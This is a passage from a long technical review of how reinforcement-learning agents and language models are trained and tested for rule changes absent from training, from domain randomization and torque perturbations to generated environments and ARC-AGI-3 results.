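4. If the average is at least 20, the algorithm moves that limit outwards by a small step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the limit inwards.
5. The policy keeps training on environments drawn from the current ranges, and the algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4.

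Akkaya and colleagues measure how wide the ranges have become by averaging the logarithms of their widths. With d features, and limits φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ for feature i, this is

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\varphi_i^{H}-\varphi_i^{L}\right)$$

Widening the ranges gradually also makes training faster. In simulation, policies trained on fixed wide ranges from the start learned more slowly, and the wider the ranges, the longer they took.

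The algorithm chooses values only for the features that people have decided to vary. For the cube, the designers listed more than 30, including the size of the cube, the friction of the fingers, the strength of the motors and the delay before an action takes effect. If designers added a parameter for the number of keys a door requires, the same algorithm could move from one-key to two-key doors when the agent was ready. But as Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge, the algorithm cannot randomize an effect that the simulator does not model.

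### A random network as a stand-in

To represent effects that they had not modelled, they added a second neural network, the random network adversary, which interferes with the hand. Nobody trains this network. The program gives it new random weights at the start of each episode and keeps them fixed until the end. The network receives the positions of the fingertips and the state of the cube, and outputs an action of its own, which the simulator mixes with the policy's:

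$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{random}}$$

It also pushes and twists the pieces of the cube. Automatic domain randomization sets the strength of both kinds of interference, just as it sets the range of friction.

Because the weights stay fixed, the interference follows a consistent pattern within an episode. For example, one finger might always bend too far when the cube is near the thumb. No designer has to think of that fault or explain its possible cause. Akkaya and colleagues also trained adversaries to make the policy fail, but policies trained against random networks transferred better to other simulated environments. They suggest that variety matters more than the opponent's strength, though they give no figures for this comparison.

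### What the hand managed

The researchers gave each policy 10 trials with the block on the real robot. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. A policy trained with hand-set randomization ranges averaged 2.7 targets, and the policy trained with the widest automatic ranges averaged 32.0.

That gap overstates the effect of the ranges, because the second policy had trained for longer and at a larger scale. After equal training of about two weeks, the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 2.7 and the one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The same two policies had scored 42.5 and 40.5 in simulation, so the simulated test did not predict that one of them would fail on the robot. By the measure above, the typical automatic range was about 1.6 times as wide as the hand-set one after equal training, and at least twice as wide for the best policy. The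 comparison does not separate the effect of wider ranges from that of the random network.

The Rubik's cube was much harder. Scrambling it fully, which is as difficult as solving it, took 43 flips and rotations. In 10 trials with a cube whose built-in sensors measured the angles of its faces, the best policy completed at least half of the sequence 60% of the time and all of it 20% of the time. When the angles came from cameras instead, those rates fell to 20% and zero.

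All of these trials used the robot that the designers had measured and simulated. To test the best policy under different conditions, they interfered with the hand while it worked. The table compares each change with the features they list as randomized.

| Change to the real robot | What training had varied | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| A rubber glove on the hand | Friction and size of the hand's parts | Partly on varied axes, possibly beyond their range |
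| Straps tying fingers together | How far each joint could move, but no links between fingers | New axis |
| A blanket over the hand and cube | Lighting, colours, camera positions and image noise, but no covering objects | New axis for the vision system |
| A pen and a toy giraffe poking the cube | Random forces on the pieces of the cube | Resembles the random network's pushes |

The hand still managed several flips and rotations under every condition, which is encouraging, particularly for the straps and the blanket. But Akkaya and colleagues did not quantify these tests, so it is unclear how much the glove, for example, reduced performance. They also do not report the same tests for a policy with narrower training, so the results do not show that randomization is why the hand kept working.

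An unplanned test had a worse outcome. The team's earlier block policy averaged 18.8 targets when they first reported it, but 4.0 when they ran it again for the cube project. With 10 trials each time, the drop is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably real. Akkaya and colleagues presume it happened because both the physical set-up and the simulation had changed. Among other things, they had extended the rubber on the fingertips and replaced a pulley in the wrist. These changes were ordinary maintenance and improvement, but a policy trained with extensive hand-set randomization apparently could not handle them.

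### Random forces instead of a list

The properties randomized in training a four-legged robot can include gravity, the mass and length of each part, the strength and damping of the motors, and several kinds of sensor noise. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) replaced such a list with two settings in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*.

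Their policy chooses a target position q* for each joint, and a simple controller converts this into a torque, or turning force. During training they add a random torque:

$$\tau = K_p(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot q + \tau_{\text{random}}$$

The first term pulls the joint towards its target, and the second slows the joint down. For half of the simulated robots, the program draws a new random torque at every control step, which is known as random force injection. For the other half, it draws one random torque per episode and holds it constant. The designers only have to set the maximum size of each kind of torque.

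Random torques can replace a list because many physical changes have the same effect on a joint as an extra torque. Take a joint with moment of inertia I and a load g(θ) that depends on its angle θ. If the robot picks up something heavy, both quantities change, and the equation of motion becomes

$$(I+\Delta I)\,\ddot\theta + g(\theta) + \Delta g(\theta) = \tau$$

Moving the new terms to the other side gives

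$$I\,\ddot\theta + g(\theta) = \tau - \Delta I\,\ddot\theta - \Delta g(\theta)$$

A load on a robot's joint acts as an additional torque. For instance, a 3 kg load held 0.3 metres out from the joint adds about 9 newton-metres while the robot stands still. A policy trained with constant torque offsets of up to 20 newton-metres has already dealt with torques of that size, although nobody programmed loads into the generator.

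Campanaro and colleagues tested this on a simulated ANYmal robot climbing stairs. The robot's base weighed 27 kg throughout training and from 22 to 65 kg in the tests, so the generator had never varied mass. Policies trained with constant offsets, alone or together with changing torques, had success rates on average 53% higher than policies trained only with changing torques. They often did about as well as a policy trained with a long list of randomized features and a learned model of the motors, and sometimes did better.

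The researchers then mounted a robotic arm, which training had not included, on ANYmal's back. The policies with constant offsets now had success rates about 62% higher than those with only changing torques. A real ANYmal also walked with an arm that its simulator had not modelled. On rocky ground, which was absent from training, fewer of the simulated robots survived strong disturbances.

These comparisons show which kind of random force works better, but they do not include a policy trained without any. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) found that policies for another four-legged robot transferred to reality, and withstood common disturbances, without any randomized dynamics. With some other design choices, policies failed to transfer even with randomization. A robot's ability to cope with an unlisted change may therefore come from the design of its controller.

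### Disturbances that depend on the robot's state

Constant or purely random torques are still a narrow kind of disturbance. They don't include, for example, the torque from a spring, which increases the further the spring is bent. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) extend the argument about extra torques to a whole humanoid robot. They show that every setting of a simulator's parameters is equivalent to a function from the robot's state to extra joint torques. Domain randomization can produce only the functions that the simulator's equations allow, so they instead draw the functions from small neural networks with random weights. As with OpenAI's random network, the weights change between episodes and stay fixed within them.

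They compared three ways of training TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. The first used ordinary randomization of friction, mass, damping and other parameters. The second used a version of Campanaro and colleagues' random forces. The third used random networks, and the only other physics it randomized was a short delay. They trained each method with several random seeds. In the tests of speed and soft ground below, the robot was commanded to walk at 0.8 metres per second.

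| Simulated test | Listed parameters | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, normal joints | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Average speed, springs added to the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Policies still walking after 60 seconds on soft, uneven ground with altered feet | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Success within the parameter ranges used for ordinary randomization | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
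| Success with wider ranges and varied ground friction | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |

None of the three generators had modelled elastic joints, so the springs were a new kind of change for all of them. People could have anticipated such a change, since OpenAI's list for the hand included joint stiffness. The policies trained with random networks did best, but still lost more than half their speed. This may be because the springs disturbed the joints more strongly than training had. The springs exert 250 newton-metres per radian, while training limited the extra torques to 50 newton-metres, so a spring exceeds that limit once its joint moves more than about 11 degrees from its resting position.

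The fourth row is perhaps more surprising. The policies with random networks had never trained on varied masses or damping, yet they did better across those variations than the policies with listed parameters, which had. But the policies with listed parameters were slow even with normal joints in the first test, so they may have been a weak baseline.

Cha and colleagues also had the real robot walk across a gym mat 6 cm thick. Training had not varied the softness of the ground either. All the policies trained with listed parameters fell, those trained with random forces had mixed results, and all those trained with random networks got across. Together with the tests of added mass, this is the best evidence so far that training can prepare an agent for a change in something its designers did not vary.

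### What random forces cannot imitate

The evidence covers only changes that act on the robot as additional forces of moderate size. Researchers already disagree about whether random forces can stand in for delay. Campanaro and colleagues argue that random torques imitate it, because they make a joint reach its target earlier or later than usual. *HiLo* (2025), which applies their method to a humanoid, objects that the method does not account for slow responses, and adds a delay explicitly. Cha and colleagues also randomize delay separately. The difference between a late command and the current one depends on what the policy has just requested, while a randomly drawn torque does not.

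Making the disturbances larger or more general also has drawbacks. When Campanaro and colleagues pushed the base of the robot with random forces of more than 5 newtons, or twisted it with torques of more than 3 newton-metres, the policy learned to bounce on all four legs at once. This gait withstood pushes but wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot. Campanaro's and Cha's teams both limited some kinds of disturbance so that their policies would learn to walk normally.

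Other changes have no equivalent force. If the robot has to go to a different place, or its camera fails, no extra torque at the joints reproduces the problem. Forces can't reproduce most rule changes in a game either. If a door now needs two keys, for example, it stays shut when it would previously have opened.

The nearest equivalent in the grid world would be a generator that makes actions fail at random. Suppose the door stays shut on 10% of pushes, even when the agent uses the matching key. The best response is to push again, which works nine times out of ten. Fetching another key takes longer and never helps, so the agent learns to keep pushing with the same key. If the door then needs a second key, the agent will keep pushing, much as the one-try policy did, even though pushing again no longer works.

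A force can represent many causes because the same response, applying more or less torque, works for all of them. With discrete rules, two causes can look alike but need different responses, as when a door stays shut because its lock is jammed or because it has a second lock.

### Learning the rules during an episode

An agent could tell a jammed lock from a second lock by trying things and remembering the results. Akkaya and colleagues base their training on RL², a method that uses ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a policy that does some learning of its own. The policy needs a memory, such as a recurrent network, which carries numbers from each step to the next. At the start of an episode, the generator draws rules that the policy cannot see. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward for the episode, so it favours policies that adapt in context, using early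 steps to find out which rules apply and later steps to exploit them.

Akkaya and colleagues expect this to happen when the training environments are too varied for the network to memorize a solution to each, as with the transformers that switched to a general method once they had enough training tasks. They found that the hand's policy did store information about its environment. They trained a small second network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were little better than guesses at the start of an episode but soon became more than 80% accurate. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50–60%, possibly because mass matters less for turning the faces. In the block task, policies with wider training ranges stored more information about the block's size.

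Size and mass were both on the list, so this shows that the policy could identify the settings of rules that training had varied. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulated trials, changing the environment after the hand's 10th and 30th flips of the cube. Before the first change, the time per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds to 4 as the policy got used to its environment.

In one version of the test, the program drew new values for all the randomized features. Flips immediately slowed and failures became more common, then both improved. When the program erased the policy's memory but left the physics alone, flips also slowed, but failures hardly increased. Outdated information therefore seems to have caused more failures than missing information. The new values all came from the ranges used in training, but training normally drew them once per episode, so the timing of the change was new.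 The recovery shows that a policy can sometimes revise what it has learned about its environment, even if training never required it to.

In another version, a random joint of the hand stopped moving. Training had randomized the strength, friction and range of the joints, but had not included a disabled joint. Whether the fault is seen as an extreme setting, with the range of movement reduced to zero, or as a new axis of variation, it was outside training. The failure rate jumped and then gradually fell. But the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was disabled from the start, and in those trials it never did as well as with an intact hand. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy's memory may have become partly fixed on the old conditions, or that the policy needed more time.

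This test comes close to the missing experiment because training varied many rules of the hand's physics and the test then changed something else. But it included no comparison with policies trained on fewer varied features, so it doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the breadth of training.

Memory helps a policy only with information it has to find out for itself. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (2025) trained one walking policy on up to 10 million simulated robot bodies in a run, with different sizes, weights, joints and motors. The training program gave the policy a description of each body, then slightly altered some of the values without passing on the changes. A description makes it easier to control many known robots, but it has to contain an entry for whatever differs. If a motor weakens in use, the description will be wrong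 until someone corrects it, and it cannot include a fault that no entry covers.

Memory has a similar limit when the policy has learned which possibilities to check. An agent that cannot see the door's colour, and has learned to try the four keys in turn, can open a door that needs one key after another. But if the door needs two keys at the same time, the agent will try each key separately and fail every time. Its memory then contains a record of four failures that no training episode could have produced, and nothing in training determines what it does next.

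### Learning after the change

The remaining option is to let the agent keep learning in use, which doesn't require training to have anticipated the change.

WorldCloner, the method that edits explicit rules, shows how much experience an agent needs to learn a new rule and how much it needs to learn to act on it. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes each rule as a set of conditions, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent stands at the door with the yellow key and uses it, the door unlocks. The conditions are ranges of values, such as all the squares from which the agent can walk forward. When the agent sees a familiar effect in a new situation, WorldCloner widens the range. When the effect contradicts a rule, WorldCloner splits the range and writes a new rule for the exception.

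After training, the program stops learning and compares each prediction with what happens. If the same prediction fails repeatedly, it starts learning again. It needs only one observation to correct the rule about the door. But a separate neural network controls the agent's behaviour, and that network has to learn a new route to the goal. To speed this up, the program uses its corrected rules to simulate some of the experience, and the network learns from 60% real and 40% simulated steps. When the simulated share was higher, the agent did not fully regain its performance.

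Even so, WorldCloner took almost a million real steps to adapt to the new key, as in the earlier comparison. An agent can thus learn a correct rule for the door almost immediately and still need hundreds of thousands of steps to get through it reliably. DreamerV2 needed fewer real steps but more computation, with 382 million policy updates against WorldCloner's 1.6 million, because it trains its policy only on predicted episodes.

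*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) reduces the experience an agent needs to adapt to a change by having it relearn only the part of its plan that failed. The agent starts with a list of known actions, including what each requires and achieves, and a planner that combines them. In a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, its task is to make a pogo stick, which involves cutting trees, making planks and extracting rubber. When a step in the plan fails, the agent uses reinforcement learning from that point, earning a reward for reaching any state from which the rest of the plan can continue. Once it has learned a skill that achieves this, it stores the skill and returns to the plan.

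In one test, the agent could suddenly cut trees only with an axe. In another, the table it needed for crafting caught fire, and the agent had to put the fire out with water. Across five such scenarios, three versions of RAPid-Learn took between about 1,300 and 37,000 steps to adapt, and after adapting they succeeded in 84% to 99% of episodes. Two methods that retrained a complete policy took between about 69,000 and 808,000 steps in four of the scenarios. They never solved the fifth, in which rubber came only from a new kind of tree and the agent had to place a tap one square away from it.

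This efficiency depends on a lot of prior knowledge. The agent has a correct description of the old rules and can tell which objects and actions are new, so it tries those more often. The method responds only to changes that make a step fail, so it would not notice a new shortcut. It also assumes that the goal stays the same and that some plan can still reach it. WorldCloner likewise assumes that the reward, the available actions and what the agent can observe do not change. Neither method needs a list of possible rule changes, but their designers still had to decide which parts of the world would stay fixed.

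The hand's policy adapted much faster. Its two disturbances were 20 flips apart, or about 1,000 control steps, and most of the recovery happened in that time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the policy had already trained on a very wide range of physics, while the agents in the other two studies had trained under only one set of rules. Neither of those studies compared its method with a policy that had both a memory and training under varied rules. That comparison would show how many steps of relearning varied training can save after a change nobody listed.

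## Can the generator produce kinds of rules its designers did not list?

Relearning after a rule change can take an agent hundreds of thousands of steps, so it would help if training could include changes its designers had not thought of. People listed the axes by hand for most of the generators described so far. Researchers have tried to automate this work, first with programs that choose the settings and later with programs that write whole environments.

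### Letting a program choose the settings

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) starts from the critics' concern that listing every relevant case may be impractical or impossible. In unsupervised environment design, developers supply an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of obstacles, and an algorithm selects which settings to train on. Domain randomization is the simplest version of this method.

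Their own algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks. An adversary builds an environment, and two agents then attempt it several times. One is the protagonist, which the designers want to train, and the other is the antagonist, which helps the adversary. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

$$\text{Regret} \approx \max(\text{antagonist's returns}) - \text{mean}(\text{protagonist's returns})$$

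Nobody has to know the best achievable return, because the method uses the antagonist's best return in its place. The adversary gets no reward for impossible environments, since both agents fail in them. If agents get more reward for solving an environment faster, the adversary does best by building the easiest environment that only the antagonist can solve, so the environments get harder as the protagonist improves.

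Dennis and colleagues tested this on a grid where the adversary placed the agent, the goal and the obstacles. Protagonists solved two difficult mazes designed by people in 40% and 18% of trials, while agents trained by domain randomization never solved either. Both methods could place obstacles anywhere, but random placement was very unlikely to form anything like a maze.

A generator can therefore be able to express an environment and still almost never produce it. If p is the probability of drawing a certain kind of environment, the chance of seeing at least one in n draws is

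$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np \quad \text{when } np \text{ is small}$$

Take a board with 7 rows and 10 columns, where each square is a wall with probability one half. A simple maze might have three walls across the board, each with one gap, separated by clear rows. Each wall has 10 possible positions for its gap, so

$$p = \left(\frac{10}{2^{10}}\right)^3\left(\frac{1}{2^{10}}\right)^4 \approx 8.5\times10^{-19}$$

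Even in 2 million draws, the chance of seeing one such maze is about 2 in a trillion. Choosing levels by regret can make useful environments far more common, but it cannot produce environments outside the range of the free parameters, such as a board with a two-key door.

ACCEL, the level-editing method tested earlier on misplaced cheese, can reach unlikely levels gradually. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), it started with empty rooms and could add or remove blocks and move the goal, and the mazes grew steadily more complex. The method assumes that a small edit changes regret only slightly. This assumption is reasonable for adding one block to a maze, but less so for changing discrete rules, where a second lock can turn certain success into certain failure.

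Newer methods still search a space that people have defined. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, arrange environments in a graph, where each step increases a parameter or makes an edit that adds complexity. The graph helps an agent work through the set of environments efficiently, but it doesn't add new ones.

### Terrain that evolves

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) let environments and agents develop together in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. POET keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with its own simulated two-legged walker. It makes random changes to courses whose walkers are doing well, discards those that are too easy or too hard, and adds the most novel of the rest. It also tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

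The original POET described each course with a few hand-picked numbers, such as stump height, gap width and ground roughness. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Random changes can add units and connections to this network, so the terrain can become more intricate without limit. The original POET stopped finding new, solvable challenges after about 20,000 rounds, while the enhanced version was still finding them after 60,000. The longer run took 12 days on 750 processor cores.

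The enhanced version also measures novelty without a list of features. It ranks all the walkers by how well they do on a new course, and the course counts as novel if the ranking is unusual. For example, a walker that holds one leg high wastes energy on flat ground but may do best among tall stumps. This measure could apply to any kind of rule, but it ignores differences between scores that are all very low, so a new rule that defeated every agent would not count as novel.

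Even the most intricate terrain is only a line of ground heights, so it cannot include ice, wind or a different reward. Wang and colleagues expect obstacle courses to run out of new challenges eventually. The walkers also tended to specialize in particular courses, so the results show that the system can invent challenges but provide much less evidence about whether one agent can handle an unfamiliar one.

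### Environments written as code

Computer code can describe much more than terrain. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads descriptions of tasks that agents have learned or failed, and proposes a new task in words. A language model then writes Python code that sets up the world, updates it at each step, calculates the reward and decides when the episode ends. OMNI-EPIC compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it is not interesting. Otherwise, an agent trains on it.

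In a run of 200 rounds, the researchers skipped the training and assumed that agents could learn every task. The initial tasks had no moving objects, but the system later wrote tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers. In one shorter run with training, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check rejected one as uninteresting.

Python can express any environment that a computer can simulate, but this version of OMNI-EPIC writes environments only for the PyBullet physics simulator. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a later version could modify simulators or write new ones. They could not find the generated environments online, but cannot rule out that similar ones were in the language model's training data.

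*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model to vary the rules of Craftax, an existing game in which players gather resources, fight and descend through dungeons. The code the model writes can change how much damage an attack does, what unlocks the next floor, the layout and the player's starting equipment. The game's engine stays the same, and each goal combines achievements that the game already has. A single agent trained on these versions and on the standard game, where its average return was 17% higher than that of the best alternative method. It also won some late-game fights that earlier methods never won. The varied rules were practice for one known set of rules, so the result does not show whether the agent could handle an unknown set.

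### PlayTrain's games and variants

Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PlayTrain*, made it much cheaper to write new games. A language model turns a short description into a JavaScript game that people can play in a browser and agents can train on at about a million steps per second. They made 24 copies of games from two standard test collections, Atari and Procgen. They also made two games based on commercial titles that had not been available for this kind of training, and four variants of existing games. These six games together took 26 calls to the language model and cost less than a dollar.

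Truong and colleagues distinguish parametric variants, which change values such as gravity, from structural ones, which change how the world is built. A third kind changes only the appearance.

| Variant | Their category | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout with several balls | Parametric | Smaller bricks, three balls at once, and lost balls do not return |
| Q*bert on a big map | Structural | A flat map much larger than the screen replaces the pyramid |
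| Flappy Bird with a hoop | Structural | The bird must fall through a hoop instead of flying through gaps |
| Frostbite in a jungle | Visual | Jungle scenery replaces the ice |

These categories do not separate new rules from new settings. The Breakout variant is parametric but changes what happens when the player loses a ball, while the Q*bert variant is structural but mostly changes the layout. The hoop comes closest to a new kind of rule, because it changes what the player has to do to succeed.

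Four automatic checks confirm that a game works with standard training software, repeats exactly when given the same seed and actions, produces usable images that change over time, and calculates rewards and endings consistently. They do not check whether the rules match the request. Truong and colleagues use human play-testing to find mismatches, and say that a definitive evaluation of a new game still requires it.

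The researchers trained agents on both the original games and the variants, but did not report how agents trained on the originals performed on the variants, or the reverse. For the 24 copied games, they tested the agents on eight new levels each. They instructed the language model that a level's seed must not change the core mechanics or rewards, so these tests covered new levels under the same rules.

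PlayTrain also depends on a person to ask for each variant. Its motto is "What I can describe, I can create", and it lets designers build their ideas much faster, but it does not supply ideas they lack. Truong and colleagues suggest that systems like POET could use PlayTrain to add new features to their search, in which case a program would request some of the variants.

### Worlds learned from recordings

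Designers can also avoid writing rules by training an agent inside a learned model of its environment, as in DreamerV2. Such a world model can generate the next image from recent images and actions. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained world models for seven Procgen games, using a million recorded steps from 200 levels of each. Their agents trained only in episodes that these models generated from recorded starting scenes, and a selection method favoured scenes from which the agent seemed to have the most to learn.

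On new levels of the real games, these agents scored 17% to 48% more than the best of six methods that learned directly from the recordings. In CoinRun, they averaged a return of 6.2, against 5.3 for the best of those methods and 5.4 for an agent that used the world model without the selection method, so most of the gain in that game came from choosing which scenes to practise.

All the recordings of a game followed the same rules. A world model trained on doors that always open with one key has no data from which to learn that a door might need two. DreamerV2 had a similar problem when its model kept predicting that harmless lava was deadly. A world model may mistakenly predict that a door won't open, but such errors need not resemble any change that could really happen. Güzel and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the imagined scenarios depends on the diversity of the data.

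Larger world models learn from much more varied data. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in 2025, generates interactive worlds from written descriptions, so a user can ask for situations that no single game contains. But the rules of these worlds exist only in the network's weights, so nobody can inspect them the way they can inspect code, as Truong and colleagues point out about earlier Genie models. A designer who asked for a two-key door would have to test the door repeatedly to find out whether it always needed both keys.

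### From possible rules to likely ones

For a generator that writes code, the probability that a new rule reaches the agent has three parts:

$$p = P(\text{proposed}) \times P(\text{works} \mid \text{proposed}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{works})$$

The chance that the language model proposes a given kind of rule depends mainly on its knowledge and instructions. The chance that the code works depends on the programming language, the simulator and the model's skill. The chance that the environment is kept depends on the filter, which discards environments as uninteresting, too easy or too hard. Suppose a model proposed a two-key door once in 1,000 environments, its code worked 80% of the time, and the filter kept 5% of the working versions. The combined probability, p, would then be 0.00004, and a run of 200 environments would have a 0.8% chance of including such a door.

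A generator's instructions can make a rule less likely to appear without ruling it out. JavaScript can easily represent a two-key door, but PlayTrain's standard instructions are to avoid games where players collect keys and then unlock doors, so that agents can learn each game quickly. The model still copied Heist, a Procgen game with keys and locks, when given the original source code.

Filters can remove the changes that would expose a weakness. Mitsides and colleagues score an environment by its learnability, s(1 − s), where s is the agent's success rate. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. A one-try policy never opens a two-key door, so both s and the score are zero. PAIRED would also assign such a door zero regret unless its antagonist had learned to open it. OMNI-EPIC's language model responds to failures similarly. After an agent failed to push a box to a target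 on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing objects across them.

These filters are useful because an agent learns little from tasks it always fails. A generator might also reach a hard rule through easier ones. For example, it could put the second key beside the door, where an agent would sometimes pick it up by accident, and then move it further away. But the generator would have to propose that easier version first.

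For ordinary changes, the language model's knowledge is probably the least restrictive of these limits. Its training text describes far more games, machines and accidents than one design team could list, and a door with two locks is a familiar idea. So a code-writing generator can remove the need for a hand-written list of axes, but it cannot guarantee that any particular change will appear.

### Tests outside the generator

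Few of these studies tested whether their agents could handle rules from outside the training set.

| Method | What the trained agents faced in tests |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | Mazes designed by people, and a hopping robot with altered mass and friction |
| Enhanced POET | Courses made by the system, mostly with a specialist walker for each |
| OMNI-EPIC | The task that each agent had trained on |
| Dreaming in Code | The standard game, which was also part of training |
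| PlayTrain | New levels of the same game |
| Imagined Autocurricula | New levels of the same game |

PAIRED's hopping robot is the only clear test on physical changes that the generator had not made directly. During training, the adversary could add torques to the robot's joints but could not change mass or friction. When mass and friction did change, the PAIRED robot did better than one trained against an adversary that only tried to make it fail. This fits the earlier evidence that extra forces can substitute for some physical changes, but Dennis and colleagues did not compare the PAIRED robot with one trained under random torques or no added torques.

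Better evidence that breadth can help comes from a generator with a hand-written list. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built DiscoGen, which generates research tasks for AI agents that design machine-learning algorithms. A task might ask for a better way to train an image classifier. For a research area with m parts of an algorithm that the agent may rewrite, d datasets and b versions of the underlying software, the number of tasks is

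$$N = 6b\,(2^m-1)\,(3^d-2^{d+1}+1)$$

The factor of 6 comes from combining three ways of scoring a task with two kinds of starting code. The agent must have at least one part to rewrite. Each dataset is used for development, used for final testing or left out, with at least one for development and one for testing. Six parts, four datasets and two software versions give 37,800 tasks, and DiscoGen as a whole has billions.

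Goldie and colleagues used different numbers of these tasks to improve an agent's written instructions. Instructions developed on more tasks worked better, even in research areas that none of those tasks covered. But the agent was already a general-purpose language model, and the new areas used the same task format, so it did not have to discover an unannounced change in how its actions worked.

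## What do language models show about games with unseen rules?

Most of the agents described so far trained in one environment or one family of environments. A general-purpose language model is trained on a vast amount of text and then on many kinds of task, so a rule that is new in a game may resemble something from its training. In 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tested how well such models work out the rules of games they have never played. Scores rose from under 1% in March to 100% in November.

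### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 handmade games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and responds with one action at a time. Each game uses some of the same controls, which are five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, and nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. At launch, models were told only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win and how to format a reply.

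The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics the player has already learned. The grid world used here could be such a game if it had plain shapes instead of pictures. In the first level, the player might learn that touching a small shape opens a barrier, and a later level might have a barrier that needs two shapes.

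The developers also tried to keep the games different from each other. They checked whether a single program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, which would suggest the games were too similar. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden, using 55 to test commercial models and 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

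Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. If a strong but typical human player finishes level l in h_l actions and the agent takes a_l, the agent's score for that level is

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and an agent that never finishes gets zero. Beating the human baseline earns a small, capped bonus. The score for a game is an average in which later levels count for more:

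$$E = \frac{\sum_l l\,S_l}{\sum_l l}$$

In a game with five levels, an agent that matches the human baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The bonus cannot raise a game's score above the finished levels' share of the total weight.

Most people score below 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

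### From under 1% to 100%

The best model at launch in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the hidden games. An agent would get about the same score if it finished only the first level, at human speed, in one of every 13 five-level games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next-generation models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both stayed below 1%.

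The table shows how quickly this changed. The harness is the software that passes observations to the model and controls what it can remember. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning from move to move and summarises long histories.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
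|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the next version was the first model to reach 100%. The December figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

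Because the score squares the ratio of actions, a fairly capable agent can get a middling score. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%, close to Astra's result with the standard harness. An agent that played most levels perfectly and never finished the rest could get the same score.

A separate competition requires entries to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it in December with a score of 72.56%, and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. These systems had far less computing power than the commercial models, which means much of the ability to learn an unfamiliar game no longer depends on having the largest model.

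### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the short notes attached to them, but had to interpret the game anew each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

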